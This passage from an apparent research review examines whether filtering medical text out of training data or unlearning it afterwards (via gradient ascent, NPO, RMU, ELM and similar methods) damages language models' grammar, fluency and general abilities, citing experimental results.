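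The average drop in accuracy may make the models look more robust than they were. Filtering generally narrowed the gap in probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which can happen without lowering accuracy. Accuracy fell least where the gap had been wide before filtering. Some filters were also narrow. For pairs like "this book" and "these books", the filter removed only sentences that used nouns from the test, so the model could learn the rule from other nouns.

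### A rare phrase and its common relatives

Misra and Mahowald used the same method to find out where indirect evidence comes from. Their 100-million-word corpus contained 2,448 detected examples of the pattern in "a beautiful five days". A model got a test item right if it ranked the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without those examples scored 47%.

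In another version of the experiment, Misra and Mahowald replaced the examples with scrambled versions, such as "five beautiful a days". The models trained on this text scored 37% on the scrambled phrases, which they had seen, and about 43% on the English ones, which they hadn't. The rest of English evidently supports the English order but not the scrambled one. Simple models that count sequences of up to four words scored 0% on the original test, so memorised word sequences can't explain the result.

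Much of the support for the unseen pattern, as in "a beautiful five days", came from phrases that treat several things as one quantity, such as "a few days" and "Five miles is a long way to go". When Misra and Mahowald removed these as well, the probability of the pattern fell by an average of 36.5%. Removing a much larger amount of random text did less damage. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look more similar to the pattern, made almost no difference. Models that had seen real examples of the pattern depended much less on any of these related phrases.

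The variety of the examples mattered too. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into a half with many different words and a half that repeated the same ones. Models generally learned the pattern better from the varied half, although varying only the numbers made little difference. This fits Bybee's claim about type frequency.

### Learning about a word nobody has used before

Oba, Oseki and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024). They added sentences to a corpus instead of removing them. Each new sentence contained an invented word, written here as *wug*, whose grammatical properties the small model had to learn. For example, to prefer "Wug has devoted herself" to "Wug has devoted himself", it had to learn that *wug* is female.

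Some models were trained on the test sentence itself. Others were trained on sentences with the same structure but different words, such as "Wug is painting herself", or with a different structure but the same information, such as "Wug judges her work". Each model's sentences appeared up to 100 times in training. Training on the test sentence generally helped. Training on the same structure with different words helped in only about half of the seven grammatical patterns, and training on different structures rarely helped.

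In one case, extra training made the models worse. A reader of "Every lion hunts what no prey can wug" can tell that *wug* takes an object, because *what* is its object. But *wug* comes at the end of the sentence, and the models apparently learned that nothing should follow it.

In these tests, Oba and colleagues used arbitrary symbols for the invented words and left out plural endings. When they switched to word-like inventions with an ordinary plural *-s*, the models scored between 81% and 91% on three kinds of agreement before training on any of the new words. So the models had already learned the general rule and had only lacked a clue that the word was plural.

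By the same reasoning, a model trained without medical text should be able to write "the stents were", because the ending of *stents* marks it as plural. But it may omit the object that *intubate* needs, since nothing in the verb's form shows that it needs one. Such a loss would affect the grammar of medical words but not English grammar in general.

### Finding the sentences that matter most

Filtered-corpus studies can test only the sources of evidence that researchers think of in advance. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues instead ranked every sentence in a corpus by how much it helped a model with a given pattern. They used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would differ if one sentence had been missing from its training text. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model 2.4 million times, once without each sentence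 in the corpus.

Dai and colleagues first define a smooth measure of the model's grammar. For each BLiMP pair, they take the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and convert it into a loss, −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m). If the two sentences are equally probable, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the grammatical one is about twenty times as probable, m is 3 and the loss is 0.05. The average loss therefore depends mostly on pairs where the model is unsure or wrong.

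The next step compares two gradients. A gradient lists how much a loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Let q be the gradient of the grammar loss and gᵢ the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on training sentence i. With N sentences in the corpus, removing sentence i changes the grammar loss by approximately

(1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

If the two gradients point the same way, learning to predict the sentence also improves the model's grammar, so removing the sentence should make the grammar worse. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to changes that only slightly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. H is too large to compute exactly, so Dai and colleagues approximate it. They also divide each score by a measure of the size of the sentence's gradient, since a few unusual sentences would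 otherwise dominate the ranking.

They applied this to the 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues studied, using five models that differed only in their random starting parameters. For each phenomenon and model, they set aside the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then removed those sentences, trained the model again from the same starting point and tested it on BLiMP pairs they had not used for the ranking. For comparison, in separate runs, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, or the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs.

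Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon in every model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The table shows the accuracy for six of the fifteen phenomena, averaged over the five models.

| Example of the pattern | Random sentences removed | Sentences with shared vocabulary removed | Influential sentences removed | Extra loss |
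|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress crumples. | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| Carl cures those horses. | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer. | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% | 12.3 |
| Should I ever join? | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% | 29.3 |
| Only Bill would ever complain. | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% | 41.9 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized. | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 |

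Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by a median of 0.3. The effect was larger between closely related patterns. "Those horses" and "those purple horses" shared 38% of their influential sentences, and removing the sentences for one lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points. If all of grammar depended on the same evidence, as the strong prediction requires, accuracy on the other phenomena should have fallen much more.

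The largest drops are hard to interpret because most were on patterns the models had barely learned. Before any removal, the models scored 55% on "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 31% on "Should I ever join?". A model that had learned nothing about a pattern should score about 50%, so a score of 6.3% means it consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues suggest that removing the sentences may simply have changed the models' preferences among the test's sentence templates. The drop on "Only Bill would ever complain" is more worrying, because the models fell from 82% to 42% on that phenomenon.

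### Structure matters more than vocabulary

To see what the influential sentences had in common, Dai and colleagues also counted how many of the direct-evidence filter's structural conditions each sentence met for each phenomenon. In the 11 phenomena where they could compare the two groups, influential sentences met these conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random ones. Their vocabulary was only 15% to 33% closer to that of the test pairs than the vocabulary of random sentences was.

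For example, one test sentence is "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential training sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". The two share almost no words except *themselves*, but in both, the pronoun refers to a plural subject that continues after its first noun.

Some sentences counted as indirect evidence showed the grammatical pattern directly. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" shows agreement between *those* and a noun, and it counted as indirect only because *products* was not on the filter's list of nouns. But this doesn't explain the results for sentences with shared vocabulary, which also came from outside the direct evidence. The accuracies that Dai and colleagues report imply that, for the median phenomenon, removing those sentences lowered accuracy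 by only 0.1 points more than removing random ones. The main exception was the pattern in "Should I ever join?", where the extra loss was about 10 points.

Influence functions often rank the wrong sentences highly, which is another reason for caution. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions on patterns whose examples they had already located. With the best version, examples of the pattern made up about 86% of the ten most influential sentences for "There are few cars", but only 30% for "The boy hurt himself". Many of the others were still relevant, including sentences like "The boy hurt his knee". Dai and colleagues confirmed by retraining that their 60,000 sentences mattered, so ranking errors don't undermine the losses they measured. But because of such errors, a different set of 60,000 might have done even more damage.

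### Does a larger corpus make up for the missing examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the examples themselves, in corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens, by cutting every sentence that their filters identified as containing one of four patterns. The first is the agreement of words like *himself* with the person they refer to. The second is the rule that words like *anymore* need a negative or similar context. The third is the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and the fourth is word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?". The table shows accuracy with the examples and then without them.

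| Pattern | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself. | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| I'm not playing anymore. | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| There are few cars. | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Which girls ran? | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

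With 5.6 billion tokens, the models trained without examples scored near or below chance on three of the four patterns. They generally improved as the corpus grew, but so did the models trained with examples, and the gap didn't close. The models trained without examples did well only on the fourth pattern, "There are few cars." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples of it, and the pattern also seems easy to learn.

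The figures are rough because each comes from a single training run, and the test for *anymore* had only 100 sentence pairs. The score of 30.5% for *himself* at 1.3 billion tokens is well below chance and may be partly an accident of that run.

These losses are much larger than the average of about 5 points that Patil and colleagues found, probably because the filters were broader. One of Patil and colleagues' filters removed *himself* and similar words only after a subject with a relative clause, and left in sentences like "Mary's brother hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove the pattern throughout the corpus. A model can apparently learn a pattern without one of its uses if others remain in the training text, but even a huge amount of unrelated text doesn't make up for losing all of them. A medical filter would do this kind of damage only to patterns that hardly occur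 outside medicine.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on facts. They removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact the model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on 601 facts with enough support in the corpus fell from 18.8% to 15.1%, which at first seems a surprisingly small drop.

The filtered model forgot more than that average suggests. The full model knew about 113 of the 601 facts, and the filtered model failed on 52 of them, nearly half. It also got about 30 facts right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing Warsaw from the text also removes it as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals, which makes it easier for the model to choose Prague for the Czech Republic. Some of these changes may be random variation between training runs.

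### From patterns to subjects

A filter for medicine selects text mainly by its vocabulary and subject, while a model seems to learn a grammatical pattern mainly from text with the same structure. Removing medicine should therefore do little harm to a model's grammar, unless medical writing has an unusual structure. Dai and colleagues came fairly close to testing this inference in their vocabulary comparison. They removed sentences chosen by their words, which was usually no worse for grammar than removing random sentences. However, they took those words from BLiMP's everyday sentences, and a medical filter would remove much more of the corpus than the 2.5% removed in their comparison.

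Dai and colleagues' main result is closer to a worst case for a removal of that size. They removed the sentences that seemed to matter most to one grammatical pattern, whereas a medical filter would remove such sentences only by coincidence. For two such patterns, removing only the top 20,000 sentences caused about 60% of the damage caused by removing all 60,000. So the harm depends heavily on whether the removed text happens to include a relatively small group of sentences.

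Dai and colleagues trained only small models, with 67 million parameters, and only on Wikipedia. Earlier research they cite found that the training text that influences larger models tends to share fewer words with the test sentences. If so, choosing text by vocabulary should affect a large model's grammar even less.

Unusual structures could still be an important exception. Wikipedia may show what happens when a register is missing. It has almost no conversation, and only about 0.01% of the sentences in Dai and colleagues' corpus are questions containing a word like *any* or *ever*. Their models preferred sentences like "I should ever join" to questions like "Should I ever join?" in more than two-thirds of cases, although the models' small size may be part of the reason. Patents, the largest component of Sindlinger and colleagues' corpus, are another likely case because each patent claim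 is a single, extremely long sentence. A filter that removed patents for their technical content would also remove many of the corpus's longest sentences and any patterns that occur mainly in them.

Most medical writing is less unusual than a patent claim, but clinical notes are at least as unusual because they omit articles and use clipped sentences. Researchers can use influence rankings to check which grammatical patterns are at risk before anyone trains a model without medical text. A pattern is likely to suffer if medical text makes up a much larger share of the sentences that most influence how a model learns it than of the whole corpus.

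## What does unlearning after training cost?

Unlearning can destroy almost all of a model's language ability or lower its scores on most tests by only a few points, depending mainly on the method. Because unlearning changes the parameters directly, it can damage even grammatical patterns that are common in the retain domain.

### Gradient ascent on one sentence

Ordinary training changes a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers its prediction loss. Gradient ascent unlearns by doing the opposite on the forget set. As *Erasing Without Remembering* writes it, the procedure minimises

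−E[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on a text y that follows x, E is the average over the forget set, and θ stands for the parameters. Minimising the negative of the loss maximises the loss.

Suppose the forget set contains "The nurses on the ward were giving the patient a dose of insulin". If each word is one token, the sentence has 13. Five are medical terms: *nurses*, *ward*, *patient*, *dose* and *insulin*. The other eight are *the* (three times), *on*, *were*, *giving*, *a* and *of*, which are common in English text on any subject. The loss adds up −ln p for all 13 tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each. Gradient ascent on this loss therefore lowers the probability of *were* after a plural subject and *of* after *a dose*, as well as that of *insulin*.

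The model computes a score for each possible token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the actual token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so it affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. If *of* has a probability of 0.95 and *insulin* 0.05, the first reductions are proportional to 0.05 and 0.95, and well-learned grammatical choices change little at first. But the reduction for *of* grows as its probability falls, and the procedure has no natural end because the loss it maximizes, −ln p, has no upper limit. The formula also doesn't specify what the model should predict instead.

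Unlearning can damage a model well beyond the text it targets. In *OBLIVIATE*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2025) removed the Harry Potter novels from a model and added up the probabilities it gave to the novels' actual tokens. The total fell from about 2,560 per document to about 10⁻¹⁵ after gradient ascent, so the model had stopped predicting even *the* and *of* in that text. Its MMLU score also fell from 46.4% to 26.9%, close to guessing, and its fluency score fell from 4.02 to 1.00.

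Unlearning even a small set of facts can damage a model's other knowledge. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to remove 40 facts about the world from two models with 7 billion parameters. They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. The models scored 0.82 and 0.86 on such facts before unlearning and zero afterwards, even on the facts they were supposed to keep. Li and colleagues class both models as "non-functional". The damage was milder when they removed 20 invented facts about contracts, which the models had learned in a short extra round of training. Scores on the other contract facts fell from 1.0 to 0.69 and 0.76.

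### NPO and RMU

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gradient ascent with a brake. Its loss is

−(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(f_θ(x) / f_target(x)))]

where f_θ(x) is the probability that the altered model gives to a forget text x, f_target(x) is the original model's probability for the same text, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The constant β determines how soon the brake takes effect.

If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, differentiating the loss shows that an NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). Both r and the multiplier start at 1. *Erasing Without Remembering* sets β to 0.1, so once each of the 13 words has become about 35 times less likely, r is about 10⁻²⁰ and the multiplier is about 0.02. At that point, the steps barely change the model.

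NPO limits how much the model changes but not which words it affects. The ratio covers the whole sentence, so *the* and *of* can contribute to its fall as well as *insulin*. In the Harry Potter experiment, NPO kept MMLU at 44.9%, but fluency still fell to 2.97. NPO also removed less knowledge of the novels than gradient ascent did. Accuracy on four-choice questions about them fell from 37.6% to 30.7% with NPO and to 26.4% with gradient ascent.

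RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, dates from 2024 and works on a model's internal representations. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, which later layers use to predict the next token. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless numbers when it reads forget text. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its loss as L_F + αL_R, where

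L_F = E[Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²]

L_R = E[Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²]

M(t) is the list of numbers that the altered ("updated") or original ("frozen") model produces for token t. The forget term L_F pulls the numbers for forget text towards c·u, a random direction u multiplied by a constant c. The retain term L_R, weighted by α, keeps the numbers for retain text where they were.

All 13 tokens in the nurse sentence, including *of*, get the same meaningless target. But the numbers for *of* also depend on the words before it, so the model can learn to scramble them after "giving the patient a dose" and leave them unchanged after "a slice". If the sentence opens a document, the first *The* has no medical word before it, so the two terms pull the same numbers towards different targets.

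### How retain text limits the damage

Most methods now train on retain text at the same time, which greatly reduces the damage to general performance. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* by removing the retain term from their own method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Without it, the model scored 23.6% on MMLU, compared with 56.6% for the full method. It scored 1.2 on MT-Bench, a set of open questions that another language model grades out of ten, compared with 7.1 for the full method.

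The form of the retain term also matters. In *Editing as Unlearning*, gradient ascent alone reduced both scores on retained world facts to zero. Adding the ordinary prediction loss on retain text raised them to 0.62 and 0.52, but adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the same text left both at zero.

Another way to limit the damage is to give the model something definite to predict instead. ELM has the original model predict a forget text after two different introductions, one presenting the author as a novice in the subject (c₊) and the other as an expert (c₋). It then trains the altered model towards probabilities proportional to

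P(x_t | x_<t) · [P(x_t | c₊, x_<t) / P(x_t | c₋, x_<t)]^η

where x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text before it, and η sets the strength of the change. If novices and experts are equally likely to write *of* after *a dose*, the ratio is 1 and *of* keeps its standing against other such words. If an expert is three times as likely to write *insulin*, its ratio is 1/3. This looks like a way of removing the five medical words and sparing the other eight. However, Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, at which a word that experts use only 1% more than novices becomes about 150 times less likely relative to a neutral word. The method may therefore remove the expert's style along with the subject.

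PERMU, the method in *Erasing Without Remembering*, adds random noise to the name of the thing a sentence is about. This hides the subject, so the model predicts the next word mostly from grammar and context. If noise hides *insulin* in "Insulin lowers", for example, the model should still predict a noun phrase but give *blood sugar* a lower probability. PERMU subtracts C times the original prediction from this blurred one and trains the model towards the result. A larger C removes more of the target knowledge but also worsens performance on questions the model should still answer. When C rose from 0.1 to 1.0 in a small model, the probability of the answers it was supposed to forget fell from 27% to 1.5%, but the combined score on retained questions fell from 50 to 37.

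Xu and colleagues' method, OBLIVIATE, uses GPT-4o to pick out the words to suppress, such as names and places. It also trains the model on similar documents, documents in other styles, and Wikipedia. It removed about as much Harry Potter knowledge as gradient ascent, yet the model's MMLU score stayed at 45.6% and its fluency score at 4.11.

OBLIVIATE reduced the total probability of the novels' tokens from 2,560 to about 7, so the model had stopped predicting most of the ordinary words in the novels too. The retain text probably confined the damage to the novels, which suggests that a model can lose the ability to predict English in one context and keep it in others.

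### Repetition and gibberish

*Erasing Without Remembering* measures fluency by n-gram entropy, −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k), where f(k) is sequence k's share of all the two- or three-word sequences in the output. An answer with 16 different sequences, each occurring once, scores 4, and an answer that alternates between two sequences scores 1. After unlearning facts about invented authors, the model averaged 4.31 with gradient ascent, 4.32 with NPO and 4.65 with PERMU. Instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten, which changes no parameters, gave 4.28.

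By this measure gradient ascent did no harm, but it removed very little. The experimenters adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models about equally useful. After gradient ascent, the model still gave the answers it was meant to forget a probability of 83%, compared with 15% for a model that had never seen them. Even so, when asked about an invented author's first book, it garbled her name and repeated the same phrase.

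Gandikota and colleagues measure fluency by having a second model compute the perplexity of the altered model's answers about the removed subject. For Zephyr-7B, perplexity rose from 6.0 to 24.8 after unlearning with RMU and to 10.9 with ELM. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, because repetitive text is easy to predict. For Llama3-8B, RMU lowered perplexity from 9.1 to 4.1 but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 3.9.

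When Gandikota and colleagues used an adversarial prompt to try to extract virus knowledge, the RMU model's answer included "to be stopped whereas fit" and soon broke down into fragments and symbols. ELM usually answers in English sentences but goes off topic. It answered a question about how a virus contributes to cancer with a chatty ramble about computer viruses and video games. The content was useless and the register was wrong, but most of the grammar was intact.

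After RMU, Zephyr-7B seems to produce gibberish mostly on the removed subject, since its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.3 to 7.2. Gibberish on one subject is still a loss of general language competence, because someone who has never studied virology can write a grammatical sentence about viruses, even if it is wrong.

### Adjacent domains and shared facts

RMU was an early success at removing hazardous knowledge without an obvious loss elsewhere. Gandikota and colleagues tested the altered Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 30.5% on biology and from 44.3% to 27.3% on computer security, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell by only one point, to 57.5%, but both RMU and another unlearning method, ELM, slightly lowered accuracy on harmless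 MMLU subjects close to the removed ones. Removed knowledge also often returns with further training. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained the ELM model on the forget text, its biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%.

With real subjects, it is hard to tell whether a loss in an adjacent domain is a mistake, because nobody can say exactly where a subject such as virology ends. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing 120 professors and writing about them in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. After training Llama-3-8B on all five documents, they tried to make it unlearn one. A perfect method would remove only that document's own 12 professors, since the other four documents still describe the shared 60.

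The table compares four of the nine tested methods to a model trained from the start without the document. Scores in every column except the last measure how closely answers match the correct ones.

| Method | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in the kept documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
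| Gradient ascent with retain text | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Every method left too many of the unwanted facts in place and removed too many that it should have kept. Some loss was inevitable because Jeung and colleagues ran each method until the score for facts in the kept documents fell below 70. But under eight of the nine methods, the score for shared facts fell proportionally more than the score for facts in the kept documents. Giving the retain text more weight helped only up to a point, and it also left more of the unwanted facts in place.

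Grammar is an extreme case of shared content. Verb agreement appears in every document, and a method that can't distinguish shared from unique content does nothing to protect it. Training also includes far more examples of agreement than of a fact about an invented professor, which may make agreement harder to dislodge. The small drop on the general tests is reassuring, but it doesn't show that grammar is unharmed, because none of the six tests measures grammar. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) list the tests in an earlier version of the study, and they cover general knowledge, science, arithmetic, trivia, truthfulness and social bias.

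### Distant abilities

The effect on distant abilities depends heavily on the model. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one point, but when Gandikota and colleagues applied it to other models, Llama3-8B fell from 62.1% to 40.1% and Mistral-7B from 59.7% to 27.1%. Zephyr had an advantage because RMU's developers had chosen settings for it. ELM was more consistent, lowering those two models' scores by about 4 to 5 points. Larger models lost less. With the best version of ELM, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 80.8% to 78.8% and Llama3-70B from 77.7% to 75.7%, although both scored close to chance on the biology and security questions.

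Newer methods still give unreliable results. Atil and colleagues changed RMU so that it adjusts only the direction of the internal representations and learns the weight α during training. They tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a score that multiplies the amount forgotten by MMLU accuracy above chance. The new method scored best on three models, but on Llama3.1-8B it scored zero, compared with 0.29 before any unlearning, presumably because MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Ordinary RMU changed the score by no more than 0.01 on three of the four models.

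Atil and colleagues also tried a similar objective on toxic language, which is more a way of writing than a body of facts. Toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%, while a method that acted on several layers at once reduced it by 6% to 24%. This suggests that a procedure designed to remove a subject's facts may leave much of the subject's style.

### Removing one kind of text at a time

If unlearning worked precisely, researchers could use it to learn which abilities depend on which text. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B and 48 sets of text, from books to code in a single programming language. They alternated gradient ascent on a sample of the chosen text with ordinary training on other text. Whenever perplexity on the other text rose above its original level, they trained on that text until perplexity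 fell back to that level.

To check the method, they removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measured perplexity on other subjects.

| Wikipedia articles | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.60 | 28.14 | about 400% |
| Physics | 5.48 | 10.64 | 94% |
| Chemistry | 5.47 | 7.75 | 42% |
| Biology | 5.66 | 6.97 | 23% |
| Economics | 5.51 | 6.66 | 21% |
| Psychology | 6.15 | 7.05 | 15% |
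| History | 5.41 | 6.06 | 12% |
| Law | 4.69 | 5.08 | 8% |
| Linguistics | 5.85 | 5.97 | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the last four subjects as unaffected, which understates the effect on psychology and history, but the order of the subjects is roughly as expected. The linguistics figure is the most useful for judging grammar. Linguistics articles are written in the same formal English, so serious damage to English in general should have raised their perplexity too. A 2% increase adds only about 0.02 to the average loss, but because that loss is averaged over all tokens, even this small rise could hide some grammatical damage.

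The method also requires the model to lose some of its English on mathematical text, along with its mathematics. It stops when the altered model predicts the target text as badly as the original model predicts the same text cut into short pieces and shuffled. A model that had lost only its mathematics would still do better than that, because it could use grammar to predict the ordinary words in a mathematical article.

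Zhao and colleagues then ran 31 tests for each of the 48 sets. Unsurprisingly, removing code from GitHub, a site for sharing programs, lowered the score on one programming test from 12.8% to 1.2%, and removing Wikipedia lowered the score on a test of question answering in several languages from 23.7% to 7.1%. Removing books had the broadest effect, causing larger than average losses in 16 of 19 groups of abilities.

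### Real dependence or a blunt tool?

Other results suggest that much of the damage came from the unlearning procedure. Seventeen of the sets each contained solutions to programming problems that use one technique, such as binary search. Removing any of the 17 lowered the score on a reading test for middle-school pupils from 40.4% to between 28.7% and 33.1%. Zhao and colleagues think code helps models understand relationships in text, but it is hard to believe that understanding a school reading passage depends on binary search in particular, and about equally on each of the other 16 techniques.

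C4, a broad collection of web pages, is the closest thing in the study to a random forget set. Removing a sample of it lowered the reading score to 30.5%, about the same drop as removing the programming solutions caused. So most of that drop probably has little to do with the content of the removed text.

The same comparison makes one finding about books look more like real dependence. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. The original model scored 73.3%. It scored 72.6% after the removal of C4 and between 71.7% and 72.4% after the removal of each programming technique, but only 63.2% after the removal of books, which fits the graded prediction. Removing GitHub code also lowered the score, to 66.5%, which is harder to explain.

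Zhao and colleagues also looked at which words in one line of Python became harder to predict after they removed other programming languages. The loss rose mainly in comments and in keywords that the languages share. It rose for *class* after they removed C++, which has classes, but not noticeably after they removed C, which doesn't. This looks like the programming equivalent of two registers sharing a construction. However, removing Shell had the same effect as removing C++, even though ordinary Shell scripts don't define classes.

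Gandikota and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the unlearning method itself can cause damage. They ran ELM on Zephyr-7B twice, once with unrestricted changes to the chosen layers and once with only a simpler kind of change called a low-rank update. The biology score fell close to chance in both runs, to 25.4% and 29.7%. But the unrestricted run scored 45.2% on MMLU and 3.4 on MT-Bench, while the restricted run scored 56.6% and 7.1. If the abilities these tests measure had depended on the removed knowledge, they should have declined about equally in both runs. The higher scores in the restricted run show that most of the loss was avoidable.

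None of these results comes from BLiMP or a similar test of grammar. Zhao and colleagues included a test of word meaning, but the original model scored 49.5%, where guessing gives 50%, so the test couldn't detect damage from unlearning. The studies show that unlearning can ruin fluency, but not whether the gentler methods weaken particular grammatical patterns.

An experimenter could test whether grammatical knowledge depends on medical text by making three copies of a model and having one unlearn medicine, another legal text, and the third a random sample of text. Once each copy had forgotten its target to the same degree, the experimenter would run the BLiMP grammar benchmark on all three. General damage from unlearning should look similar in every copy, but if some grammatical knowledge does depend on medical text, the copy that unlearned medicine should show extra losses on patterns learned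 largely from that text. The comparison should include equally rare patterns learned from other sources, because general damage may affect rare constructions first.

Brief further training on non-medical text would provide another check. If the unlearning procedure only disturbed the model's grammar, this training should repair it without restoring the medical knowledge. If the grammar depended on medical examples, the training should fail to repair patterns that are rare in other text. Zhao and colleagues' alternating procedure is a rough version of this check. Training on other text kept the average loss on that text close to its original level while the model's mathematical ability remained badly damaged, which suggests that most of the general harm didn't depend on the missing subject.

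## What does filtering a domain out before training cost?

In tests so far, filtering medicine out of the training text makes a model lose some knowledge of biology but does very little other harm. Unlike unlearning, filtering doesn't train the model against anything, so any harm must come from the missing text. But almost none of these tests measure grammar, and the filtered models are less fluent when they write about medicine.

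### What happens to "insert the catheter"

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The students watched her insert the catheter and then wrote a report." A document filter gives the whole document one score for medical content. If the score is too high, the filter removes the whole document, so the model never sees the words about the report or those about the catheter. Otherwise, the model trains on all of it.

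Token filtering scores each token separately, but Rathi and Radford want it to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". To label these phrases, they use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features that each tend to respond to one topic. They found about 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it very strongly. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one medical feature responds to it at all, and this step repeats until no more tokens qualify. *Catheter* might qualify by itself, then *the*, then *insert*. Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. Its labels differ from the originals on about 11% of tokens.

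The training program can treat the marked tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads them, but the program ignores how well the model predicted them. In replacement, the program also replaces each token with a marker that means "hidden".

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | the whole sentence | every word |
| Document filtering | nothing | nothing |
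| Loss masking | the whole sentence | every word except *insert the catheter* |
| Replacement | The students watched her (hidden) (hidden) (hidden) and then wrote a report. | every word except *insert the catheter* |

Both kinds of token filtering remove some ordinary English. "Watched her insert" has the same pattern as "watched her leave", but the filtered model isn't trained on this example to predict the plain verb form after *her*, or *the* after the verb. With loss masking, the model can still use the phrase to predict *and*, whereas with replacement it has to predict *and* after three blanks. Rathi and Radford describe this as a trade-off, because masking keeps the context intact but may let the model learn something about the medical words from it.

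Document filtering removes much more ordinary English than token filtering does. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering also leaves many medical tokens in the training data, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one.

The definition of medicine matters too. Rathi and Radford's definition excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy, health policy and everyday references to the body, so their experiments remove most clinical knowledge but leave some discussion of illness and care. A filtered model may still be trained on "They put her on antidepressants" in an article about depression, and learn from it how *put her on* is used with treatments.

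### Medicine removed from small models

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They measured how much medical knowledge a filtered model had lost by calculating how little training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training computation with token replacement and about one thirtieth with document filtering.

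The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and made no noticeable difference in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. On 3,000 everyday instructions, the filtered models' answers were very slightly worse than the unfiltered model's. That comparison used one training run per model, so the difference could be due to chance.

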